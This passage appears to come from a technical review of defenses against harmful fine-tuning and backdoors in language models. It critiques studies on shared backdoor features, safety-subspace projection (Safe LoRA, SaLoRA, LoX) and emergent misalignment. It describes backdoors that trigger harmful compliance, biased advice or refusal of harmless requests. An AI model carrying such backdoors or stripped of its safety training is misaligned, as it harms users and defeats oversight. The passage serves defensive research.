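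In BERT and RoBERTa models, Luong and Chen found that the LoRA updates were far weaker than the pretrained weights across layers, so ordinary LoRA rarely reaches the threshold. Their remedy trains the update to rely less on the pretrained weights, then scales it up. They report much lower attack success with little loss of accuracy. The scaled-up update overpowers the backdoor but may not remove it.

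They also compared the leading direction of each LoRA update with the 32 strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. The highest cosine similarity was generally low but not zero, which they treat as a sign that LoRA may reinforce the trigger. But some similarity would arise by chance, since the best match among 32 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.08. The strongest pretrained directions also may not be the ones the backdoor uses, so the comparison can't show whether clean training affects the backdoor.

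Khilar, who used full fine-tuning throughout, found that one epoch of clean training left attack success at 99%. This supports the view that low rank is not the main obstacle to removing a backdoor, at least for short training. However, Luong and Chen cite earlier experiments in which full fine-tuning erased more of a backdoor than LoRA did.

### Do unseen backdoors use the same features?

The strongest claim that different backdoors share directions comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They looked for shared directions in activations, using sparse autoencoder features like those in the persona experiments. They started with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third made it refuse to work without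 a password. For each backdoor, they gave the original and backdoored models the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activity differed most between the two models.

Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so random lists would produce about 0.005 such features on average. Chance therefore doesn't explain the overlap, but some of it may reflect fine-tuning in general, because Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original model rather than with one trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

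They then suppressed the five features one at a time in four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success in all four, by 96% for a backdoor that flips the model's judgment of a text's sentiment, 79% for one that gives unsafe advice to users in a certain country, 44% for one that refuses harmless requests, and 42% for a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly. Suppressing another feature eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the first sentiment backdoor.

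Removing the features from the activations during training also blocked several backdoors. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. In the smaller Gemma 3 model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

Detection transferred less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the others without retraining. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. As a baseline, they tested a direction from the SVD of a weight difference. Their published averages include the training backdoor, so the table averages their results for only the five other backdoors they tested in every model, using whichever of their two classifiers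 did better overall.

| Model | Feature classifier | Weight direction | Weight direction, sign corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a score well below 0.5 may only mean that the direction points the wrong way. The last column reverses the direction wherever it scored below 0.5 on the harmful-compliance backdoor itself. After this correction, the weight direction averages 0.58 across the six models, compared with 0.70 for the classifier, and beats the classifier on Llama. Weight directions therefore transfer somewhat better than the original scores suggest, but still poorly. Even 0.70 is far too low for practical use, because a monitor with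 that score would miss many triggers or raise many false alarms.

Some backdoors fall outside the shared features. The classifier scored 0.52, barely above chance, on the backdoor planted by weight editing. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli food, after which it favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. None of the five shared features reliably controlled this bias, but two others, specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did.

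The evidence does not support the claim that one subspace covers unseen backdoors. Several backdoors seem to share features in the activations, and suppressing those features can stop some backdoors the defender has never seen. The claim has hardly been tested for weight updates, where a single direction that transfers is weak evidence for a larger shared subspace. Even a shared subspace would not be enough for a defense on its own, because benign training may use the same directions, as it did in the vision-language models described earlier. For now, a recipient who has both the base and the tuned model will learn more from decomposing the update than from searching it for directions found in other backdoors.

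## Are the shared directions specific to harm?

Two harmful updates can overlap because both do harm, or because both come from fine-tuning the same model. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing harmful fine-tunes with harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues made the most direct such comparison for safety removal and concluded that harmful training mostly uses the same directions as any other training.

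They used five chat models whose base versions are public: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They fully fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 math word problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' responses to other harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. They measured useful learning by accuracy on a test of elementary math problems.

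### Keeping only the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues derived their candidate safety subspace from the alignment delta, which Safe LoRA and related defenses also rely on. They applied SVD to the delta of each weight matrix and chose its strongest output directions. They then projected the math and harmful updates onto those directions and tested the resulting models. As a control, they projected the updates onto the same number of directions from a random matrix.

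The retained energy grew in proportion to the number of directions and was about the same for both updates and the random control. A quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy, as expected by chance. Harmful updates were therefore not concentrated in the alignment directions.

The number format may have helped spread the energy so evenly. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the models in bfloat16, which stores only two or three significant digits. If the optimizer also updated the weights in that format, a typical step of 0.00001 would leave any weight larger than about 0.004 unchanged. The update would then consist of scattered changes to small weights, and its singular values would look much like those of noise. Repeating the measurement at higher precision would show whether this matters.

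The alignment directions held no extra energy, but they had more effect on behavior. The table shows the scores when half of the directions in each matrix are kept.

| Model | Math accuracy, before and after training | Strongest half kept | Random half kept | Harm score, before and after training | Strongest half kept | Random half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
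| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

In every model, the strongest half of the directions passed on more of both the math learning and the harm than a random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the model is generally sensitive to changes along these directions, so such changes have large effects whatever the training data.

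The same scores are consistent with the directions being modestly specific to harm. Averaged over the five models, the strongest half of the directions delivered 47% of the full gain in math, compared with 35% for a random half, and 54% of the full rise in harm, compared with 30%. The advantage over random directions was about twice as large for harm. This is a rough estimate, because the math scores are rounded to whole points and one point is a seventh of the largest Qwen model's gain. The difference is also far smaller than the 99-to-1 contrast between harmful and benign gradients in the earlier linear example, where blocking did little damage to benign training.

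The harm wasn't concentrated in the few strongest alignment directions either. Keeping the top 1%, about 41 directions in a matrix with 4,096 outputs, reproduced between 1% and 13% of the rise in harm. In Llama 2, the score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81. *LoX* found that a few directions of an alignment delta were enough to preserve refusal, so harmful training evidently doesn't just reverse the changes alignment made.

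The harmful training also had a limited effect on the three Qwen models, which ended near 2 on a scale that runs to 5. This makes it hard to measure how much of the damage any subspace accounts for. The two Llama models provide a stronger test and show the same pattern.

### Removing the alignment directions from a mixed update

A fine-tuning provider is more likely to receive a mostly harmless dataset, so Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. As they removed more directions, both math accuracy and harmfulness fell. Removing alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, for about the same decrease in harmfulness.

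That result is based on the plots. The captions of the accompanying tables describe the opposite operation, keeping the subspace, and the scores in those tables rise as the subspace grows.

In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point under every projection, so the filter wasn't reducing harm by making the models incoherent. The models also refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so broad refusal doesn't explain the reduction. Filtering one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, did not separate harm from learning either. The results were the same for a Llama 3.2 1B model that Ponkshe and colleagues had made safer with DPO.

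### Which updates overlap most?

Even if the alignment delta points to the wrong subspace, other directions could still be specific to harm. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the strongest directions of the math, harmful and alignment updates. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should overlap most, because they change safety in opposite ways and reversing an update's sign doesn't change its subspace.

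They did not do so in any layer of any model. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but in the chat models the largest overlap was between the math and harmful updates.

The way the updates were made may explain part of this. The math and harmful runs started from the same weights and used the same recipe, while the alignment delta comes from a developer's entire post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse. The math and harmful updates could therefore resemble each other more than either resembles the delta, even if a safety subspace exists.

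Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this by making their own safety updates, training the base models only on safe answers. With these models, the math update overlapped most with the safety update, which is even harder to reconcile with a safety subspace. But the safety training worked poorly. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scores 1.74. Harmful training then raised it only to 3.84. Even if a safety subspace existed, it would be hard to detect from safety and harmful updates this weak. The math run was also five times as long as the harmful run (625 steps versus 125, with 32 examples per step).

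A larger gap is that the weight comparison includes only one harmful dataset, so it can't show whether two harmful updates share something that the math update lacks. Suppose every fine-tune uses ten directions in each matrix. Eight are common to all fine-tunes, a ninth is common to all harmful ones, and the tenth is unique to each run. A harmful update and a math update then overlap at 0.8, and two harmful updates overlap at 0.9. A researcher who measured only the overlap with math might conclude that no harmful direction exists, because the ninth direction shows up only in the difference between the two overlaps.

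### Overlapping activations can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues compared two harmful datasets in activation space. They gave models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets (math problems, harmful questions and toxic statements) and recorded the activations at the last generated token. The activations for the two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for math. Replacing the math problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal gave similar results in the smallest Qwen model.

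This overlap is weaker evidence against a harmful direction than it seems, because two groups can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmless prompts produce activations of the form (x, 1) and harmful prompts produce (x, −1), where x varies from prompt to prompt. Both groups span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly.

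Real models appear to have such directions. In the study of benign fine-tuning described in the first section, harmfulness stayed linearly decodable from activations even as refusal weakened. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger idea that a stable subspace encodes only safety and survives further training. Their evidence against that idea is fairly good, at least for subspaces built from alignment updates. However, an overlap score is not enough to support their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable.

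### Do all fine-tunes share a subspace?

The overlap between math and harmful training may be one case of a wider pattern. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture end up using the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of what they learn.

Their main test on language models used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, each trained on a different instruction task. They joined the adapters' corresponding LoRA matrices, subtracted an average, and applied SVD. In every layer, most of the information lay in 16 or fewer directions. Adapters projected onto these directions still performed well, including on tasks not used to find them. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions performed far worse. In a similar test on image classifiers, projection onto 16 directions lowered average accuracy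 from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models that had not been used to find the subspace.

If the hypothesis is right, harmful updates share a subspace because all updates do. Blocking that subspace would prevent the harm, but it would also keep the model from learning much of anything, so the overlap alone wouldn't help a defender. One of the 16 shared directions could still be specific to harm, but finding it would require comparing harmful and harmless adapters within the subspace.

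The 500 adapters may have less in common than they seem to. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, trained them all at rank 16, which is also the number of shared directions. This match could come from the way LoRA training starts. In the update BA, A usually begins as random numbers and B as zeros. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* reports that A barely moves during training. Two Llama 2 adapters trained on different tasks from the same random A ended with highly similar A matrices, while adapters that started from different random A matrices had little in common there, even when trained on the same task.

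If all 500 Mistral adapters started from the same A, their A matrices would span nearly the same 16 directions after training, even if they had learned nothing in common. It is unclear whether they started from the same A. A shared starting A also can't explain the shared directions in B, which starts at zero and was more similar across tasks and seeds than A was.

Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues had themselves looked for structure shared between adapters, to store them in less space. They approximated each update as UΣVᵀ, with the same U and V for every adapter and a separate small Σ for each. A single shared basis worked well for up to about 100 adapters, but the recommended number of directions grew with the number of adapters, reaching about 57 for 100 adapters. For 512 adapters, they used 25 groups, each with its own 16-direction basis. This structure is much less universal than a single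 set of 16 directions, although the two methods decompose different matrices, so their counts are not directly comparable.

They also found that an adapter could keep at least 99% of its performance with a relative reconstruction error of almost 0.6. Good performance after projection is therefore weak evidence that the subspace contains most of the update. The adapters do share a common component, since they compressed much better than random matrices of the same kind. Part of that component may be a habit of giving short answers in the expected form, which would help on nearly every task. The untrained model matched the expected answer exactly in only 1.8% of cases, compared with 51.4% for the adapters.

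Published criticism of the hypothesis appears scarce. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI researchers should treat network weights as a kind of data to generate, cites the finding favorably but calls it "still preliminary." The most direct objection is in a Hacker News thread that lukeplato (2025) started. A commenter, modeless, pointed out that the 500 image models were fine-tunes of a single base model and asked whether it was surprising that such models resemble each other.

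Kaushik and colleagues do have some results for networks trained from scratch. Nine image classifiers trained independently on different datasets kept an average accuracy of 77.9% on new tasks after projection, compared with 81.0% before. Their mathematical analysis shows when a shared subspace can be estimated from a limited number of models but, as they acknowledge, does not prove that one exists. The commenter's restriction hardly matters for a defender, because a provider filters updates to one known base model, and a subspace shared by all fine-tunes of that model would be enough to make sharing uninformative about harm.

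### Where the first training step points

Harmless and harmful training may be hard to tell apart from the first step. Nadaf tested this for emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For a set of questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length and computed the difference between their log-probabilities. The gradient of this difference is the direction in weight space that most quickly makes misaligned answers more likely. Nadaf then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the first step the Adam optimizer would take on each dataset.

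| Data for the first step | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| None (random direction) | 0.0000029 |

All three steps on real text point toward misaligned answers thousands of times more strongly than a random direction does, but even for the step with the largest cosine, that direction accounts for only 0.1% of the squared norm. Harmless chat scores higher on this measure than insecure code, so a provider who blocked high-scoring steps would block the harmless chat first.

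Harmful intent still had an effect when Nadaf held the content fixed by comparing insecure code with its educational version. In 69% of the 75 groups of prompts, the first step on the insecure version raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version. The average difference was about 7% of the effect common to both. So the gradient carries information about intent, but to isolate it, a provider would need a matching harmless version of each customer's dataset.

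The score also works poorly on finished models. The updates of three broadly misaligned models had cosines five to seven times lower than that of the first step on insecure code, and lower than that of the first step on harmless chat. Within a run, the first step predicted fairly well which groups of prompts would shift most later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But it mostly predicted how easily each group shifted under any training, and the educational version also raised the average margin.

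Nadaf does not establish why updates from ordinary text point this way. Perhaps any fine-tuning weakens the careful tone of the aligned answers, which would raise the margin without making the model malicious. The test also covers only a small first step of fine-tuning in one model.

### Safety training that avoids the model's main directions

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that safety can be separated from a model's other abilities if it is added with LoRA. They trained three chat models on 4,000 prompts designed to get around refusal, each paired with a safe response, and included no general data.

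In Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA training cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data cut the success rate to 0.05%, but accuracy fell to 9.3%, partly because the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless instructions. LoRA training worked less well in two other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, 7.8% of attacks still succeeded, and Mistral 7B lost about 6% of its accuracy on the knowledge test.

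To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original weight matrix. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses.

A cosine below 0.1 is close to what random directions would give. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 matrices of the relevant types, and each comparison involves 64 cosines. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of these cosines would be about 0.06 by chance. A value near chance could simply come from how LoRA is initialized. The input directions of BA lie in the space spanned by the rows of A. If A stays close to its random starting values, as it did in the Llama 2 experiments above, those directions stay nearly random whatever the model learns. Eight directions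 are also a small fraction of those a full-rank weight matrix uses.

The training method matters more here than the subject. The same safety data produced similarities below 0.1 with one method and above 0.4 with the other, so near-orthogonality depends on the method. The subject also seems to have some influence. LoRA adapters for finance and code were more similar to the original weights than the safety adapter was, and did more damage to general abilities. Mou and colleagues compared the subjects in one model, with one dataset per subject.

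The activations provide better evidence for separability. In most layers, the LoRA updates were larger than those from full fine-tuning, yet they changed the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on attacks. A safety update can therefore act mainly on the inputs it targets.

This does not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who used full fine-tuning and compared updates with each other, whereas Mou and colleagues compared safety updates with the original weights. Mou and colleagues did not test whether a later fine-tune, harmful or useful, would use the same directions as the safety adapter. Their result is a reason for a provider to add safety through a separate LoRA adapter, but it does not provide a way to recognize a harmful update.

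### The missing comparison between implants

A defense against safety removal, backdoors and persona shifts would need directions that all three share with each other but not with harmless training. None of the studies discussed so far compares weight updates for all three on one base model. Ponkshe and colleagues studied only safety removal, and Nadaf studied only a persona shift. The backdoor studies come closest because some of their backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, but they did not compare these backdoors with ordinary safety removal.

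The indirect evidence is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues found activation features common to a harmful-compliance backdoor and backdoors with different effects. But Wang and colleagues caused emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so a persona shift doesn't have to work by undoing refusal.

Much of the data for a direct comparison already exists. The insecure-code dataset has an educational version that can serve as a control, and the backdoored models of Petrowitsch and colleagues also have controls. For safety removal, the control could pair the same harmful requests with refusals. With at least two datasets for each kind of implant, a researcher could check whether harmful updates overlap more with each other than with the controls, first within each kind and then between kinds.

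A single pair of runs is not enough to isolate the harmful part of an update by subtracting a control's update from it. Suppose the two updates each have norm 1 and a cosine of 0.424 with each other, the same as adapters in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* that had different random seeds. Their difference would have norm √(2 − 2 × 0.424) = 1.07, which is larger than either update, even if the harmful data had contributed nothing. Averaging the updates from ten seeds on each side would reduce this noise to about 0.34.

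## Does projecting an update onto an alignment subspace restore safety?

Safe LoRA, the best-known defense based on the alignment delta, repairs a fine-tuned model by keeping only the part of the update that lies along the directions alignment changed. It worked very well in its first tests. But the projection also makes the update much smaller, and a small enough update does little harm whatever its direction, so the tests don't show whether the alignment directions matter.

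### How Safe LoRA works

Hsu and colleagues treat each weight matrix separately, in four steps:

1. Compute the alignment delta, V.
2. Use V to build a matrix that should project updates onto V's output directions. The exact form is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. A faster form, VVᵀ/‖V‖, avoids the inverse and takes about 9 milliseconds to compute instead of 2.2 seconds.
3. After LoRA fine-tuning, multiply the update by this matrix and measure the cosine similarity between the original update and the result.
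4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace the update with the result. Otherwise leave it alone.

The method needs no data or training. It assumes that low similarity means the update has moved away from alignment and is therefore dangerous.

The number of matrices to project depends on the threshold. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 64 in total. When about 10% of the training data was harmful, a threshold of 0.35 selected seven matrices. They projected 18 when 30% of the data was harmful, 34 when half was, and all 64 when all of it was. A provider who doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful would have trouble choosing how many to project.

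### A two-by-two example

The calculations in this subsection are this report's own. Suppose the alignment delta is the diagonal matrix V = diag(0.3, 0.4).

VᵀV is diag(0.09, 0.16), and the exact form works out to diag(1, 1), the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The same happens for any square, invertible V:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V·V⁻¹·(Vᵀ)⁻¹·Vᵀ = I

The matrices that Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned in Llama-2 are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. V, the difference between two such trained matrices, is rarely exactly singular, so its output directions usually span the whole space. In theory, the exact form of the projection should therefore remove nothing from the update.

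The faster form does change the update, but mainly by shrinking it. The norm of V is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so VVᵀ/‖V‖ is diag(0.18, 0.32). Applying this matrix to the toy update from the first section, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), gives rows (0.9, 0.72) and (1.28, 1.6). The result has 26% of the original norm and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original.

In general, the faster form multiplies the update along each output direction of V by ‖V‖ times that direction's share of V's energy. With 4,096 directions, the average share is 1/4,096, so if ‖V‖ were 4, the average factor would be about 0.001. Unlike a true projection, the faster form also depends on the size of V. A delta ten times as large would give diag(1.8, 3.2), which would make the update bigger.

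The similarity test has a related problem. If an update's energy is spread evenly over V's output directions, its similarity score is

√(participation ratio of V / number of directions)

In the example this is √(1.85/2) = 0.96. The score depends only on V, so a matrix can fall below the threshold because its alignment delta is concentrated in a few directions, whatever the customer trained on. With a threshold of 0.35, this happens when V's participation ratio is below about 12% of its maximum. Real updates aren't perfectly even, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that neither math nor harmful updates were concentrated in the alignment directions. Running the test on harmless adapters would show whether it selects the same matrices.

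### Results on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4 score responses to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They measured utility with MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10, or with the word overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries. Each cell lists the scores of the original model, the fine-tuned model and the model after Safe LoRA.

| Training data | Model | Harm score | Utility |
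|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.06 → 4.66 → 1.06 | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.10 → 4.64 → 1.10 | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.06 → 2.63 → 1.30 | 34.0% → 50.7% → 49.8% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.10 → 1.65 → 1.27 | 28.7% → 49.4% → 49.0% |
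| About 50,000 harmless instructions (Alpaca) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.06 → 2.25 → 1.09 | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 |

In the first two rows, the repaired models score almost the same as the originals on both harm and utility. Deleting the whole update would have produced the same result. Repair gave similar results after full fine-tuning of Llama 2, where the harm score fell from 4.71 to 1.05 and MT-Bench returned from 4.3 to 6.4. Ponkshe and colleagues also lowered harmfulness by removing the alignment directions from the update, the opposite of what Safe LoRA does, which suggests that the update's size matters more than its direction.

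The summarization results are more convincing, because the models became safer and kept their new skill. But Safe LoRA projected only seven of the 64 Llama 2 updates, so the skill might have survived even if Hsu and colleagues had deleted those seven instead. The method also worked less well on Gemma, where the harm score fell only from 3.80 to 2.21 and 32% of harmful requests still succeeded.

After training on purely harmful data, the two forms of the projection gave Llama 2 similar harm scores, 1.055 for the faster form and 1.18 for the exact form. An identity matrix would have left the score at 4.66, so the matrix that Hsu and colleagues computed can't have been the identity. Rounding error is a likely reason. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio of V's largest singular value to its smallest, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 million, and single-precision arithmetic can't reliably invert a matrix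 with a ratio that large. Some of the deltas may also not have been invertible. In either case, the exact form's low harm score is not good evidence for the formula.

### Deleting the selected updates instead

If the projected part of an update were safe and useful, keeping that part should work better than deleting the whole update. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in models fine-tuned on dialogue summarization data that included 100 harmful examples. It ranks LoRA layers by the distance between each update and its projection, then either deletes the updates of the ten highest-ranked layers or replaces them with their projections.

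| Model | Harmful requests answered: unrepaired | Projected | Deleted | Summary score: projected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 36.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 70.5% | 29.7% | 25.6% | 33.3 | 34.3 |

Deletion did slightly better on both measures in three of the four models. The differences are small enough to be noise, but nothing suggests that the projected part was worth keeping.

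The choice of layers may still matter, but Ao and colleagues did not report the natural control of deleting ten layers at random. Their ranking is hard to interpret because it uses the exact projection, which should leave every square update unchanged and give a distance of zero. In Llama 2, where all four fine-tuned attention matrices are square, the ranking may therefore reflect rounding error. Deleting more layers also didn't consistently make Llama 2 safer. It answered 7.9% of harmful requests with five layers deleted, 6.9% with ten and 8.6% with twenty.

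### Mixing in a safe adapter

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) selects layers with Safe LoRA's similarity test but repairs them differently. It trains a second LoRA adapter on harmful prompts with safe responses. In each selected layer, it then replaces the customer's update with a weighted average of the two adapters' updates. This requires safety data and an extra training run, although the provider can reuse the safe adapter for every customer.

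The table shows the share of unsafe responses to one set of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on math problems.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

Safe LoRA helped the Llama models much more than the Qwen models, whose harmfulness fell by only about three percentage points. SafeMERGE reduced harmfulness more on all four models and kept math accuracy close to or above that of the unrepaired models. It also made three of the models safer than they were before fine-tuning. The safe adapter must have added safety in those cases, since projecting or shrinking the customer's update would at best return a model to its original state.

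Djuhera and colleagues also selected layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. In Llama 3.1, this gave more unsafe responses (17.4%) and cut math accuracy from 78.5% to 42.1%. The choice of layers therefore matters, although part of the gap could come from how many layers each test selected. The main comparisons don't include merging an equal number of random layers, or shrinking the customer's update by the same amount without adding the safe one. This leaves it unclear how much of the benefit depends on the alignment delta.

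### Blocking a few output directions during training

SaLoRA is the variant for which size is the least likely explanation. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, collected about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses and recorded each matrix's outputs on them. They took the 32 strongest output directions as the columns of U, and multiplied the LoRA update by a fixed matrix throughout training:

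ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA

SaLoRA removes the part of the update inside its subspace, whereas Safe LoRA keeps the part inside its own. The two methods don't directly contradict each other, because SaLoRA derives its subspace from outputs on harmful prompts and Safe LoRA derives its subspace from weight differences. SaLoRA also works without a base model.

Blocking 32 of 4,096 directions would remove only 0.8% of a random update's energy. Yet after rank-16 fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe responses to 3.5% of harmful prompts with SaLoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 23.7% with ordinary LoRA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 2.9%, 8.5% and 11.7%, respectively. In a separate test on commonsense questions, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy at rank 16 and ordinary LoRA 59.2%.

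SaLoRA also initializes A and B differently, using the strongest directions of the original weights, adjusted to the new task. An existing method with a similar initialization was no safer than ordinary LoRA, so initialization alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. But Li and colleagues measured only accuracy when they tested SaLoRA without its special initialization, and their main experiments don't test blocking 32 random directions.

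SaLoRA's result for Mistral 7B is also odd for a method meant to preserve safety. The original model gave unsafe responses to 47.8% of the prompts, and fine-tuning with SaLoRA lowered this to 31.7%, so something besides preservation must have helped. The fine-tuning data in these tests was harmless, so the results provide little evidence about whether SaLoRA would work against an attacker who trains on harmful examples.

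### Amplifying alignment before release

For developers who release open weights, *LoX* proposes strengthening alignment in advance, by adding an extra copy of the strongest part of the alignment delta:

W = W_base + ΔW_align + α·Proj_k(ΔW_align)

Proj_k keeps the k strongest output directions, and α sets how much to add. The main experiments used k = 6 and α = 1.25 on a Llama 2 7B model aligned with 65,600 preference examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received the worst possible harm score after fine-tuning.

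| Fine-tuning data | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Ten examples that train total obedience | 84% | 42% |

The last row averages three runs that ranged from 12% to 77%. Amplification was less reliable on other models. On a Llama 2 model aligned with about a third as much data, the obedience attack succeeded more often with amplification (81%) than without it (69%). Two Mistral models improved by only three percentage points on Alpaca.

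Amplification also lowered the main model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 before any fine-tuning, and shortened some of its refusals to "No" or "None". More intense training can weaken the protection. With a higher learning rate on Dolly, the most helpful amplified model still complied with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 60% for the most helpful ordinary model. At the highest learning rate on math, amplification did not improve safety at two of the three checkpoints singled out in the paper and reduced it at the third.

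*LoX* bases the method on the observation that the alignment directions hold a smaller share of the model's total change from its base after fine-tuning on math. For the ten strongest directions, the share of the norm fell from 0.39 to 0.22. But adding any unrelated update also lowers this share. By this report's calculation, a random update 1.5 times as large as the alignment delta would reproduce the measurements closely:

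| Strongest directions counted | Share before | Share after | Share expected after adding a random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The factor of 1.5 was fitted to the first row, and the other rows test it. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that training on math specifically disrupts the safety directions.

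The experiments give some evidence that direction matters. *LoX* compares amplifying the top 6, 100 or 500 directions with amplifying the whole delta. At the same α, amplifying more directions adds a larger change, so a fair comparison has to match the size of the additions, which the shares above let us do approximately. When the addition was about half as large as the original delta, the obedience attack succeeded 51% of the time with every direction amplified and 55% with only the top 100. When it was about three-quarters as large, the rates were 86% and 38%. Concentrating a large addition in the strongest alignment directions therefore seems to help, although the runs vary a lot and *LoX* does not test random directions of equal norm.

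### Shrinking the update by the same amount

Lee and colleagues ran the control that the original Safe LoRA experiments lacked. They projected harmful updates to Llama-3.1-8B using a method similar to Safe LoRA's, then scaled each original update down to the norm of its projected version without changing its direction. They also projected the updates onto random subspaces of the same dimension.

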